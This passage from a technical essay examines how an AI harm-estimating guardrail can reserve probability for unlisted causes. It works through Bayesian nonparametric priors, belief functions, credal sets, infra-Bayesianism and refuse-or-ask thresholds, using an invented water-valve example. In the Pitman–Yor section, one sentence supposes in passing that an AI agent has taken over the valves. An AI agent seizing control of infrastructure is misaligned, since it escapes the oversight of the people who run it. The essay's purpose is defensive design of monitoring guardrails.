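Both figures are close to the counting estimate of 1.2%. Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022) explain why for the Pitman–Yor process in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems*. In a large sample from this process, the share of kinds that have occurred exactly once approaches $d$. Twelve of the company's 60 kinds have occurred once, a share of 0.2, so $dK$ is 12, the number that the counting estimate divides by 1,000. Balocchi and colleagues interpret the Pitman–Yor estimate as a smoothed version of Good–Turing. Under the Dirichlet process, the expected number of kinds that have occurred once in a large sample is about $\theta$, so the fitted $\theta$ of 14 is also close to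 12.

The agreement is weak confirmation because it depends on the logged incidents being spread across kinds roughly as the priors predict. Suppose 40 of the 60 kinds had occurred only once. The counting estimate would be 4%, but the fitted Dirichlet process would still give 1.4%, because the fit uses only the numbers of kinds and incidents. The Pitman–Yor estimate would stay at 1.3% until the engineers re-estimated $d$.

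The two priors also behave differently as the log grows. This table keeps the parameters fixed, and its Pitman–Yor column assumes that new kinds appear at the rate the prior predicts.

| Incidents in the log | Dirichlet, θ = 1 | Dirichlet, θ ≈ 14 | Pitman–Yor, θ = 1, d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.14% | 0.21% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.014% | 0.033% |
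| 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.0014% | 0.0052% |

When the number of entries in the log grows tenfold, the probability reserved for new explanations falls by a factor of about ten under the Dirichlet process and about six under the Pitman–Yor process. A larger discount parameter would make the Pitman–Yor probability fall more slowly.

For a guardrail, how the priors respond to surprises matters more. Suppose the next 1,000 incidents include 40 new kinds, perhaps because an AI agent has taken over the valves. With $\theta$ fixed at about 14, the Dirichlet reserve falls by half, to 0.7%, as it would have if nothing new had happened. The Pitman–Yor reserve falls only to 1.05%, because each new kind adds 0.2 to the numerator. Refitting $\theta$ would raise the Dirichlet figure to 1.1%, but the engineers would have to remember to do it.

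Balocchi and colleagues also give a full probability distribution for the missing mass. For this log, with the Pitman–Yor parameters above, there is a 95% probability that the missing mass lies between about 0.7% and 2.1%. This range is much narrower than the one allowed by the 30% limit, which holds for every possible distribution, because the engineers have assumed a particular pattern of common and rare kinds. They have also assumed the parameters. Balocchi and colleagues prove that when $d$ is above zero, $d$ can be learned from data, but no amount of data is enough to estimate $\theta$ reliably. If $\theta$ were 10 instead of 1, the estimate for the log would be 2.2%.

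### A likelihood for a component nobody has seen

So far the components have been kinds of incident that the engineers can read off the log. The prior is more useful for a reserve when the components are hidden causes, each of which gives its own probabilities to the data. The engineers then need to know what a new cause would predict. In a nonparametric prior, each new component comes from a *base distribution*, which assigns probabilities to the settings $\phi$ that a component could have. Averaging over those settings gives a likelihood:

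$$P(D \mid \text{new component}) = \int P(D \mid \phi)\,g(\phi)\,d\phi$$

Here $g$ is the density of the base distribution. Salmon thought the average over unconceived theories would require guessing the future history of science. This formula is also an average, but someone has specified both the candidates and their weights.

In an invented example, inspectors test the water in ten houses after each contamination. The engineers assume that each mechanism affects every house independently, at its own rate. Of 99 past contaminations, they attribute 69 to worn seals, which affect 80% of houses, and 30 to cracked mains, which affect 60%. They set $\theta$ to 1 and use a base distribution in which every rate is equally probable. After the next contamination, the inspectors find foul water in one of the ten houses.

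| Explanation | Probability before the tests | Likelihood of one foul house in ten | Probability after the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn seals | 69% | 0.000004 | 0.2% |
| Cracked main | 30% | 0.0016 | 34% |
| New component | 1% | 0.091 | 66% |

Every rate is equally probable under the new component, so all eleven possible counts of foul houses are equally probable and the component's likelihood is 1/11. Ordinary conditioning then raises the reserve from 1% to 66%.

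The new component also affects predictions. Given one foul house in ten, its expected rate of foul water is 1/6. If the cause of this contamination operates again, the engineers should expect foul water in about 32% of houses, compared with 60% under the two listed mechanisms alone. Until now, a reserve has needed a separate guess at how harmful an unlisted mechanism would be. Here the same base distribution provides that estimate, which in this case lowers the overall expected harm.

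*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the same calculation to spot inputs unlike those in a system's training data. The probability that an input is an outlier depends on the concentration and on how well the base distribution predicts that input on average.

The base distribution is therefore very important, and it is an assumption. The food inspector's second stand-in likelihood, which treated every rate of positive tests as equally probable, was also a base distribution. If the engineers had instead used a base distribution that favours rates around 80% (a beta distribution with parameters 8 and 2), the new component's probability would have risen from 1% to only 1.8%, and they would have blamed a cracked main.

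Analysts can check the base distribution of a nonparametric prior against evidence, which they can't do with a bare convention. If a company knows the rates of twenty mechanisms that engineers have discovered in various towns, those rates are some guide to the rate of the twenty-first. They are a better guide to mechanisms that are easy to discover than to those that are harder to discover.

### New components in an old family

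The hose in the pesticide tank contaminates one house on nearly every summer closure, but never in winter, and it never contaminates the other houses. The engineers' model can usefully detect that neither listed mechanism fits the tests, but the only new mechanisms it can add are new values of a single rate. If the valve closes again in July, the new component gives each of the ten houses a 1/6 (17%) chance of foul water, when the true chance is about 90% for one house and zero for the rest.

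Sometimes the model wouldn't even detect a poor fit. Suppose the log for one valve covers 200 closures. The 190 in winter were all clean, but nine of the ten in summer contaminated the water. The log records how long each closure lasted, how far the pressure fell and how old the pipes were, which were the same every time, but it doesn't record the date. A January closure and a July closure have identical entries, so the model has to give both the same probability of contamination, about 5%, however many components the engineers add. A guardrail would allow both closures at a 10% threshold and block both at 1%.

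If the entries are in order, an engineer reading them might notice that the nine contaminations came close together. The Dirichlet process can't use that clue, because it gives every ordering of the same cases the same probability. This property let Zabell assign probabilities to unnamed kinds, but here it excludes the only evidence of the season.

The engineers could fix this example by adding a column for the date, if they suspected that the date mattered. They could also use richer components. *Regime-Adaptive Bayesian Optimization via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses components that are each a distribution over whole curves instead of a single number. But a nonparametric prior reserves probability only for unseen members of the family the engineers chose. If that family is wrong, every component is wrong, including the ones that haven't appeared yet. The possibility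 that the family is wrong is still a catch-all with no likelihood of its own. If the engineers widen the family to contain every program or every sentence, they again have priors too small to matter and too many hypotheses to search.

So a developer who uses one of these priors would need two reserves. Let $r$ be the probability of a new component and $s$ the probability that the family is wrong. Then

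$$P(\text{harm}) = (1-s)\big[(1-r)\,h_{\text{listed}} + r\,h_{\text{new}}\big] + s\,h_{\text{other}}$$

where each $h$ is the probability of harm in the corresponding case. The prior supplies $r$ and $h_{\text{new}}$, but it doesn't supply $s$ or $h_{\text{other}}$. In the undated log, nearly all the danger of a July closure belongs in that last term.

### Extra components that explain nothing

A new component in a Dirichlet process mixture may not correspond to a real group. Biologists have used these mixtures to count populations. The program STRUCTURAMA, for example, estimates how many distinct populations a set of genetic samples comes from. Its creators demonstrated it on 216 impalas, and other researchers have since applied it to species from avocados to geckos. *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) proved that such estimates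 can't be relied on even with unlimited data, because the posterior doesn't settle on the true number of components when that number is fixed and finite. The proof covers Dirichlet and Pitman–Yor mixtures with fixed parameters and many common families of components.

*A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, from the same year, shows that the failure can be severe. Miller and Harrison take data from a single bell curve and fit a mixture of bell curves of the correct width. As the data accumulate, the posterior probability that there is one cluster goes to zero.

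The restaurant process suggests why this happens. With $\theta = 1$, the prior probability that all $n$ customers sit at one table is $1/n$, and the probability that exactly one sits alone while the others sit together is $1/(n-1)$. For 1,000 cases these are 0.1% and 0.1001%. So before looking at the data, the engineers consider "one cause plus a single stray case" very slightly more probable than "one cause". The data often can't distinguish the two, because an ordinary case is usually also fairly probable under a fresh draw from the base distribution, and any of the 1,000 cases could be the stray.

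Later work has narrowed the problem. Miller and Harrison conjectured that it could persist even if the statistician puts a prior on the concentration, but *CliPS* (2026) cites a 2023 result that the number of clusters can then be estimated consistently. The statistician can instead put a prior directly on the number of components. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) cites a 1994 proof that this gives consistent estimates for many common families.

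These remedies assume that the family is right, and Miller and Harrison expect estimates of the number of components to suffer badly when it isn't. This is probably the bigger worry for the water company. Suppose worn seals affect 90% of houses on steep streets and 60% on flat ones. The engineers' family allows one rate per mechanism, so with enough incidents the model will split worn seals into two components. The second component reflects the difference between streets, which a single rate can't represent, rather than a new problem with the pipes.

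The priors can still be useful for estimating harm. Miller and Harrison blame a misapplication of the method rather than the method itself, since in many cases these mixtures estimate the overall distribution of the data very well. The guardrail uses an average, which a few spurious components hardly change.

Many users of these models delete tiny components before counting, which is risky because the first hose incident would also appear as a component with a single member. An engineer who deleted it might lose the only warning. It would be better to send someone to inspect the house, at least when the harm was serious, and to accept that most such visits will find another worn seal.

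### Learning the family from the data

In *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories* (Henderson, Goodman and colleagues, 2010), the philosopher Leah Henderson and three co-authors propose letting the evidence change the family itself. They reject taking probability from a catch-all to give to new theories, because they see no principled way to decide how much the catch-all should start with or how to revise the probabilities afterwards. Instead, they arrange theories in levels. A higher-level theory provides rules for building lower-level theories and a prior probability for each one, so nobody has to list them all in advance.

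Their main example is about disease. In the higher-level theory, behaviours can cause diseases and diseases can cause symptoms, but no other causal links are possible. The number of diseases isn't fixed, though theories with more of them have a lower prior. Suppose doctors notice that people who work in a certain factory tend to have chest pain. Factory work is a behaviour and chest pain is a symptom, so one can't directly cause the other. The doctors could link factory work to a known disease, but that might predict other symptoms that the workers don't have. If so, a theory with an additional disease, which nobody has named or described, gains probability.

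The same idea works quite well for the hose. Suppose the engineers build a model in which valve closures change the pressure, pressure changes let material in at entry points, and each entry point contaminates certain houses in certain seasons. They leave the number of entry points open. If one house has foul water after every summer closure and its neighbours don't, the engineers can use the model to infer an unknown entry point near that house before anyone has thought of a hose. A guardrail could block the next summer closure on that basis.

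Higher-level theories can also compete with each other. Henderson and colleagues simulated noisy data from a cubic curve and compared two higher-level theories, one that builds curves from powers of $x$ and one that builds them from waves. The wave theory had the higher posterior when there were only a few data points, but the power theory correctly overtook it as the data accumulated. Henderson and colleagues score a higher-level theory by averaging the likelihoods of all the specific theories it can produce. A higher-level theory that could fit almost anything gets a low score, because most of its specific theories fit the actual data badly.

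A model can sometimes learn the general pattern of causal links before it learns the specific ones. Henderson and colleagues describe a study by Mansinghka and others with 16 variables, some diseases and some symptoms. After 20 examples, most of the probability was on links from diseases to symptoms, although the model had not yet identified which disease caused which symptom. Engineers might similarly become confident that something gets in from private premises without knowing what it is.

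However, Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that the highest level of the hierarchy has to stay fixed. They borrow Earman's distinction between weak revolutions, in which the new theory was already implicit in the space of possibilities, and strong ones, in which it wasn't. Their method handles only weak revolutions, but they argue that these happen constantly in everyday science, and that supposedly strong revolutions often owe a great deal to earlier frameworks. This seems right for most engineering hazards, which tend to be new arrangements of familiar parts. But someone still has to write the recipe, and a bad one can mislead. If the inspectors' sample bottles for one house are dirty, and the recipe for the water supply doesn't allow for dirty sample bottles, the model will infer an entry point that doesn't exist.

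Even if a theory is implicit in the recipe, a computer may never consider it. Programs usually explore such spaces by making random changes to the current theory and comparing the result with the original. Henderson and colleagues note that this search may never reach most of the space, which they mention as an advantage because the program doesn't waste time on unlikely theories. But the unexplored theories are also a risk for a harm estimator, as are the theories that LawZero's Explainer never suggests.

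### Language models as base distributions

Language models can propose a much wider range of hypotheses than a recipe with three kinds of node. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), a program keeps a small pool of competing hypotheses written in words and code, and a language model revises them as evidence arrives. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) describes a related method in which a language model looks at the current hypothesis's errors and suggests a replacement. The program always accepts the replacement if it makes the latest batch of data at least as probable as the current hypothesis does. Otherwise, it accepts the replacement with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one.

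These methods find hypotheses, but keeping a pool of them doesn't by itself reserve any probability for those the language model hasn't suggested. A developer could perhaps reserve some by treating the language model as a base distribution. The model would write, say, 200 hypotheses about the valve before seeing the night's readings. The estimator would then calculate the probability of the readings under each hypothesis and use the average as the likelihood of a new component. If the readings had a probability of 0.5 under four of the hypotheses and almost zero under the others, the average would be about 0.01.

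If the language model wrote its hypotheses after seeing the readings, they would fit too well, as de Heide warned, and the reserve would grow every night. Even if it wrote them beforehand, 200 attempts would have only about a 2% chance of including a hypothesis that the model writes once in 10,000 tries. The developer would also rely on the model's training to weight mechanisms sensibly, and would need to test on past incidents whether it does.

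Researchers in computer vision have a simpler version of the problem, since they want a system to notice objects that it hasn't learned to recognise. *Category Discovery* (2025), a survey, separates methods that only flag an object as unknown from methods that sort unknown objects into new groups. *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two. Its system assigns unknown objects to broad categories in a taxonomy that people have supplied, and learns how much room to leave in each category for members it has never seen. The reserve is again for new members of known categories, which may be enough for many decisions. For example, engineers who know only that something is flowing back from private premises already have a reason to leave the valve open.

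Zhang and colleagues also found that their original detector located most of the unknown objects and correctly labelled them as unknown, but then dropped them from its final list because patches of background had higher scores. Changing how the system ranked its detections raised the share of unknown objects it reported by 3.8% to 195.1%, relative to the best earlier method on each task. A harm estimator could lose a warning in the same way if it averages over only its ten most probable explanations to save computing time, because a new component with a probability of 1% may well rank too low to be included.

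## Belief functions and sets of probabilities in place of one reserved number

With a nonparametric prior, the engineers must still choose a probability that their whole family of mechanisms is wrong, and they may have no good reason to prefer 1% to 10%. Some theories of uncertainty let them leave part of their belief undivided among the possibilities, or work with a range of probabilities throughout, instead of choosing a single number.

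### Belief that stays undivided

Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began and Glenn Shafer developed into a general theory of evidence, assigns belief to sets of hypotheses as well as to single ones. The share of belief assigned to a set $X$ is its *mass*, $m(X)$, and the masses sum to one. Suppose an inspection supports sound pipes with a mass of 0.6 and a cracked main with a mass of 0.1, and provides no other evidence. The remaining 0.3 goes to the set of all three theories and does not have to be divided among them.

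Each claim $A$ then has two numbers. Its *belief* is the mass that definitely supports it, and its *plausibility* is the mass that could come to support it:

$$\text{bel}(A) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq X \subseteq A} m(X) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{pl}(A) = \sum_{X \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(X)$$

The cracked main has a belief of 0.1 and a plausibility of 0.4. Worn seals, which the inspection didn't address, have a belief of zero and a plausibility of 0.3.

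Shafer's version gives a belief of one to the claim that the truth is on the list, so the mass on the whole list isn't a reserve for the catch-all. Later evidence could move that mass to any of the three theories, but not to an unlisted explanation such as a hose.

Philippe Smets dropped that requirement in his *transferable belief model*. *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2013) allows mass on the empty set, which contains none of the listed hypotheses. Smets points out that people with limited understanding can list only what they can conceive of, and he interprets this mass as the belief that would have gone to the possibilities they left out. The mass builds up when pieces of evidence conflict, whereas the engineers would set their reserve in advance.

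### Two doctors who disagree

The best-known case of such a conflict comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Two doctors examine a patient. One gives a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while the other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour.

To combine the two doctors' masses, both theories multiply each mass from the first doctor by each mass from the second and assign the product to whatever the two diagnoses have in common. Meningitis and concussion have nothing in common, so their product of 0.9801 goes to the empty set. The two products of 0.0099 that pair a tumour with another diagnosis also go there. Only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 goes to a tumour, which leaves 0.9999 on the empty set.

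Dempster's rule then *normalizes*, meaning that it discards the mass on the empty set and scales up the rest to add to one. The tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely, becomes certain. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) notes that this would happen whatever positive masses the doctors gave the tumour. Smets does not normalize, so the 0.9999 stays on the empty set. He recalls giving up normalization in 1980, during a conversation with Zadeh and another colleague.

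The table compares these answers with two others. The hybrid rule from *An introduction to DSmT* assumes that at least one doctor is right. *Discounting* assumes that each doctor may be unreliable and moves part of each doctor's mass to the whole list before combining the masses.

| Method | Mass on a tumour | Where the rest goes |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 1 | Nothing is left |
| Smets | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the empty set |
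| Hybrid rule | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.0099 on each of the other two pairs |
| 10% discount, then Dempster's rule | 0.01 | 0.47 on meningitis, 0.47 on concussion, 0.05 on the whole list |

A modest discount removes the absurd result, which suggests that normalization wasn't its only cause. Each doctor had given the other's diagnosis a plausibility of zero. A Bayesian who used the doctors' figures as likelihoods would also have concluded that the patient had a tumour, because it was the only diagnosis neither doctor had ruled out.

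### What conflict is evidence of

*Reasoning with Mass Distributions* (2013) defends normalization by arguing that mass on the empty set shows only that the experts' observations were inconsistent. It objects that Smets's open list amounts to assuming that an expert can't be wrong. This objection seems unfair, because Smets recommends discounting or dropping the less reliable source when the conflict is large, though he adds that the information needed to do this has to come from outside the model.

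A better objection to treating the mass on the empty set as a reserve is that it can grow when nothing is wrong. Suppose ten independent reports each give a mass of 0.9 to sound pipes and 0.1 to a cracked main. Although the reports agree perfectly, Smets's rule leaves only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, on sound pipes and puts 65% on the empty set. Refuting a favourite theory has a similar effect. If the engineers gave masses of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to their three theories and then found that the pipes weren't sound, 0.7 would move to the empty set. A Bayesian with a 5% reserve would raise that reserve only to about 15%, provided the finding was as probable under the catch-all as under the two remaining theories.

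Conflict between sources is still worth investigating. Suppose 5% of pressure gauges are faulty, 1% of valves have an unlisted mechanism, and either problem makes a gauge contradict the other evidence 80% of the time. If nothing else causes contradictions, one contradictory gauge is five times as likely to be faulty as to have detected an unlisted mechanism. If a second, independent gauge also contradicts the evidence, the probability of an unlisted mechanism rises from 17% to 80%. The engineers can therefore learn more by replacing the gauge than by choosing a combination rule. An absence of conflict proves much less, since during the winter every source would have agreed that closing the valve was harmless.

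A guardrail that used Smets's model would also have to handle the mass on the empty set separately. This mass doesn't count towards the plausibility of anything, so if it were 0.9999, the plausibility of harm couldn't exceed 0.0001. A guardrail that checked only the plausibility of harm would then allow an action *because* the evidence about it conflicted. Smets's standard method for turning beliefs into betting probabilities doesn't help, because it normalizes first and so makes the tumour certain again.

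### A range for the reserve

Belief and plausibility look like the two ends of a range of probabilities, but *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (2013) rejects that interpretation for Smets's model. A more direct way to get a range is to use a set of probability distributions, called a *credal set*, and calculate with each one. Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism, which leaves the catch-all's prior and likelihood undetermined, can also take this form.

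Suppose the valve engineers will say only that the reserve is between 1% and 10%, and that they know nothing about the harm from an unlisted mechanism. The estimated probability of harm then runs from 2.0% to 12.0%. If they inferred from past incidents that unlisted mechanisms cause contamination in between 1% and 50% of closures, the range would narrow to 2.1–7.0%. The engineers now have to defend the limits of 1% and 10% instead of a reserve of exactly 5%. If they refused to exclude any reserve between 0% and 100%, the range of possible reserves would never narrow, because for any fixed likelihoods Bayes' rule turns that set of priors into the same range of posteriors. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) lists this problem, called *belief inertia*, as one of two well-known difficulties with credal sets.

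### Dilation

The other difficulty is *dilation*, in which a range gets wider whatever the evidence turns out to be. Suppose two coins are tossed, one fair and the other with an unknown bias. The probability that they match is exactly 1/2, because the fair coin is equally likely to match either result. If someone then sees that the fair coin landed heads, the coins match only if the biased coin also landed heads, so the probability of a match could now be anything from zero to one. Seeing tails would widen the range just as much.

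Obradović and Ziegler (2026) show in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* that standard medical advice can produce dilation. Doctors start with a probability that the patient is ill and update it using the test's *sensitivity* (the share of ill people who test positive) and *specificity* (the share of healthy people who test negative). If these rates are uncertain, the advice is to repeat the calculation for every pair of rates that the evidence allows. The test causes dilation if sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1 in at least one allowed pair, which would make the test worthless, but not in another.

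In an invented example, a patient has a 10% chance of being ill, and a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity anywhere from 10% to 90%. After a positive result, the probability of illness is between 10% and 50%. After a negative result, it is between 1.2% and 10%. A doctor who judges each option by its worst case gains nothing from a negative result, since the probability could still be 10%, and a positive result raises her worst case to 50%. She would therefore refuse to pay even a small amount for the test.

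This happens in practice partly because researchers often measure a new test against another imperfect test. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, an influential study recommended chest CT scans after finding a sensitivity of 96.5% relative to a swab test. Obradović and Ziegler reanalysed its data and found them consistent with dilation.

The catch-all is very prone to dilation. Because the food inspector had no fixed likelihood for the catch-all, five positive tests could turn her reserve of 1% into anything from 0% to 98%. Ten negative tests would leave it between 0% and 2%. Both ranges include the original 1%, and so would the range after any other set of results, unless the explicit hypotheses had predicted those results with certainty. The inspector can narrow the range by setting bounds on the likelihood. If records showed that between 30% and 90% of visits with an unlisted explanation begin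 with five positives, those results would raise the reserve to between 95% and 98%.

Some theorists regard dilation as a reason to change the updating rule. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) investigates which rules can narrow a range instead, and Obradović and Ziegler cite two recent rules that prevent dilation altogether. For a harm estimate, reporting the wider range seems more honest. The inspector's precise 1% before the tests concealed how little she knew about what the catch-all would predict, and she needed those predictions to interpret the test results.

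### Infra-Bayesianism

AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for agents whose true environment is too complex to be among their hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to every possible observation, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a partial description that many environments satisfy. The agent evaluates each plan by its expected reward in the worst of those environments. Its hypotheses therefore need to include a true partial description of the environment, rather than a complete one.

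Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working infra-Bayesian agent. In one test, the agent chooses between two arms of a bandit. It knows only that the first arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Something unknown, possibly an opponent, resets both probabilities at every step. The agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees it an average reward of at least 0.4. It would do so even if the first arm had paid better so far, because an opponent could be using those rewards as bait. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who gave equal probability to every allowed environment would also pick the second arm.

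The theory combines a set of probability distributions with an unusual way of updating. Each member of the set evaluates a plan with reward $f$ as

$$a(f) = \lambda\,E_\mu[f] + b$$

where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda$ is a scale and $b$ is an offset. When an observation rules out some histories, ordinary conditioning forgets them. The infra-Bayesian update adds the reward the agent expected from them to $b$, so that the plan that looked best beforehand still looks best afterwards. The doctor's difficulty came from evaluating her options afresh after each result. An agent that sticks to its original plan can't lose from a free test by its original standard, because one of the available plans is to ignore the result.

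Another experiment measured how much reward an agent loses through this caution. One arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in some worlds the better arm also had a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in such a world and planned for the worst case. The table shows its *regret*, the expected reward it lost compared with the best possible policy.

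| Share of worlds with a trap | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting a trap in 99% of worlds | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting a trap in 1% of worlds | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting a trap in 1% of worlds | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than the Bayesian agent that had badly underestimated the danger, and far worse than the one that had correctly judged it to be rare. But every agent had the trap among its hypotheses, so the experiment shows the effect of a wrong prior on a known danger and doesn't test how agents handle a danger that nobody has listed.

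Partial descriptions might help with an unlisted danger. The engineers could perhaps establish that, whatever the mechanism, closing this valve can't affect more than ten houses, because only ten houses are beyond it. That bound would cover the hose before anyone had thought of it. The bound would fail if the true mechanism could send contaminated water back past the valve, and the theory offers no protection when every partial description on the list is false. The working version also still handles only small sets of hypotheses and decisions without lasting consequences, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

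### Classifiers with an "unknown" answer

Image classifiers have long had a similar problem. A standard neural network ends with a *softmax* layer, which turns its scores for the known classes into probabilities that add up to one. Like the engineers' posteriors, these probabilities add up to one even when none of the classes is right.

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, replaced this layer with one called OpenMax. For each known class, they averaged the network's scores over the training images it had classified correctly and fitted a distribution to the twenty largest distances from that average. For a new image, OpenMax measures how extreme its distance is for each of the ten highest-scoring classes, lowers their scores accordingly, and adds the amount removed to an extra class, "unknown".

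Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network trained on 1,000 classes, using 50,000 ordinary images, 15,000 images from other classes, and 15,000 artificial patterns designed to fool such networks. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these images correctly than a softmax network that rejected low-confidence answers. It did well on the artificial patterns, but they concede that it probably won't reject an unknown class that differs only slightly from a known one, such as a new species of shark. They also used some images from unknown classes to tune its settings, so what it rejected as unknown depended partly on examples.

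Later work suggested that the special layer mattered less than the quality of the network. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that how well a classifier detects inputs from outside its known classes correlates closely with its accuracy on those classes. They trained a better ordinary classifier, used its highest raw score to detect unfamiliar inputs, and matched or beat the best specialised methods on several benchmarks.

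*Evidential deep learning* is closer to belief functions. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, trained a network to output an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. With $K$ classes and evidence $e_k$ for class $k$, the usual version gives

$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = K + \sum_k e_k$$

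where $b_k$ is the belief in class $k$ and $u$ is the uncertainty. If a network gave the three theories of the pipes 14, 4 and 2 units of evidence, $u$ would be 3/23, or 13%. With no evidence at all, $u$ would be one. To make a prediction, the network divides $u$ equally among the known classes. It therefore corresponds to Dempster–Shafer mass on the whole list, and none of it is for a class that isn't there.

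Critics have since questioned whether $u$ measures ignorance at all. Ignorance about familiar cases should shrink as the training data grow. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that several popular versions instead train the network towards a fixed target at which $S$ equals $K + 1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a setting the developer chooses. For ten classes, $u$ at that target would be 9% with $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.1% with $\lambda = 0.0001$, whether the network learned from a thousand images or a million. In their experiments, the networks' uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training data grew.

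Shen and colleagues think these networks mainly detect unusual inputs. They got better results by training many networks on different parts of the data and teaching a single network to imitate the spread of their answers, although this takes much more computing. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, likewise conclude that the uncertainty is relative rather than absolute. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) still defend the method in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, giving it a Bayesian interpretation, but accept that its uncertainty doesn't fall to zero with unlimited data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses the method while endorsing the advice to treat it as a useful heuristic.

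A harm estimator could use such a score to decide which proposed actions a person should review first, since that requires only a ranking. It shouldn't use $u$ as the reserve $r$ in the harm formula, because a developer could cut $u$ from 9% to 0.1% by changing a training setting. Even the ranking would miss a hazard that, like the hose, doesn't affect the network's inputs.

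## Rules for acting or refusing when there is a reserve

However the engineers arrive at a reserve, the guardrail still has to turn it into a decision about the valve. The earlier formula for a reserve of $r$ works for any action:

$$P(\text{harm}) = (1-r)\,a + r\,h$$

Here $a$ is the average harm probability under the explicit hypotheses (2.27% for the valve), and $h$ is again the probability of harm if none of them is true. With a 5% reserve and a 5% threshold, the decision depends on how the guardrail treats $h$.

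| Rule | Estimated harm | Decision at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the reserve and rescale the listed theories to 100% | 2.27% | Allow |
| Use a fixed value, $h = 0.2$ | 3.16% | Allow |
| Assume the worst, $h = 1$ | 7.16% | Refuse |
| Let $h$ be anything from 0 to 1 | 2.16% to 7.16% | Ask a person |

Dropping the reserve is the same as setting $h$ equal to $a$, and the engineers have no particular reason to do that. The fixed value also needs some support, for example from records of past closures whose cause turned out to be one nobody had listed.

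The engineers may not need a precise value for $h$, though. With a threshold of $C$, the decision changes at

$$h^* = \frac{C-(1-r)\,a}{r}$$

which is 57% here. They only have to judge whether an unlisted mechanism would contaminate the water more than 57% of the time. If past incidents let them put $h$ between 1% and 50%, the range narrows to 2.2–4.7%, and the guardrail can allow the closure without asking anyone. With a reserve below 2.8%, no value of $h$ would bring the estimate up to 5%, so all four rules would allow it.

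### Deriving the threshold from costs

The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of $h$. Bengio and colleagues leave the threshold to the designer, and in their bandit simulation they simply tried several values. Decision theory offers a way to derive one. Suppose refusing costs a known amount $c$, and harm costs $L$. Acting then costs $pL$ on average, where $p$ is the probability of harm, so the guardrail should refuse when

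$$pL > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If postponing the closure would cost the town €5,000 and contaminated water would cost €100,000, the threshold is 5%. If contamination would cost €10 million, the threshold is 0.05%, and the guardrail should refuse based on the listed theories alone. This calculation ignores any harm that refusing might cause.

A single probability threshold also works only if every harm costs the same. Pesticide from a hose could be much worse than dirt from a worn seal. Suppose contamination by an unlisted mechanism would cost €1 million, with $h$ still at 0.2. The listed theories then contribute about €2,200 to the expected cost of closing the valve, and the reserve contributes €10,000. The total is more than twice the cost of refusing, but the probability of harm is still only 3.16%, so a guardrail that checked only the probability would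 allow the closure. The developer should either compare expected costs directly or set a separate threshold for each level of severity.

### When asking a person is worth it

C. K. Chow analysed a similar third option for machines that recognise printed characters. Under his reject rule, the machine leaves a character unclassified when its best guess is too likely to be wrong, given how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

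For the valve, the value of asking depends on what the person can find out. Suppose a review costs €500. If the closure would cause harm, the reviewer notices this with probability $d$ and refuses it, and the reviewer never refuses a harmless closure. The expected cost of asking is then

$$500 + p\,\big[d\,c + (1-d)\,L\big]$$

With the town's original costs of €5,000 and €100,000, asking is the cheapest option in these cases:

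| Chance that the reviewer notices a real danger | Ask when the estimated harm is between |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% and 31% |
| 50% | 1.1% and 8.6% |
| 10% | Never |

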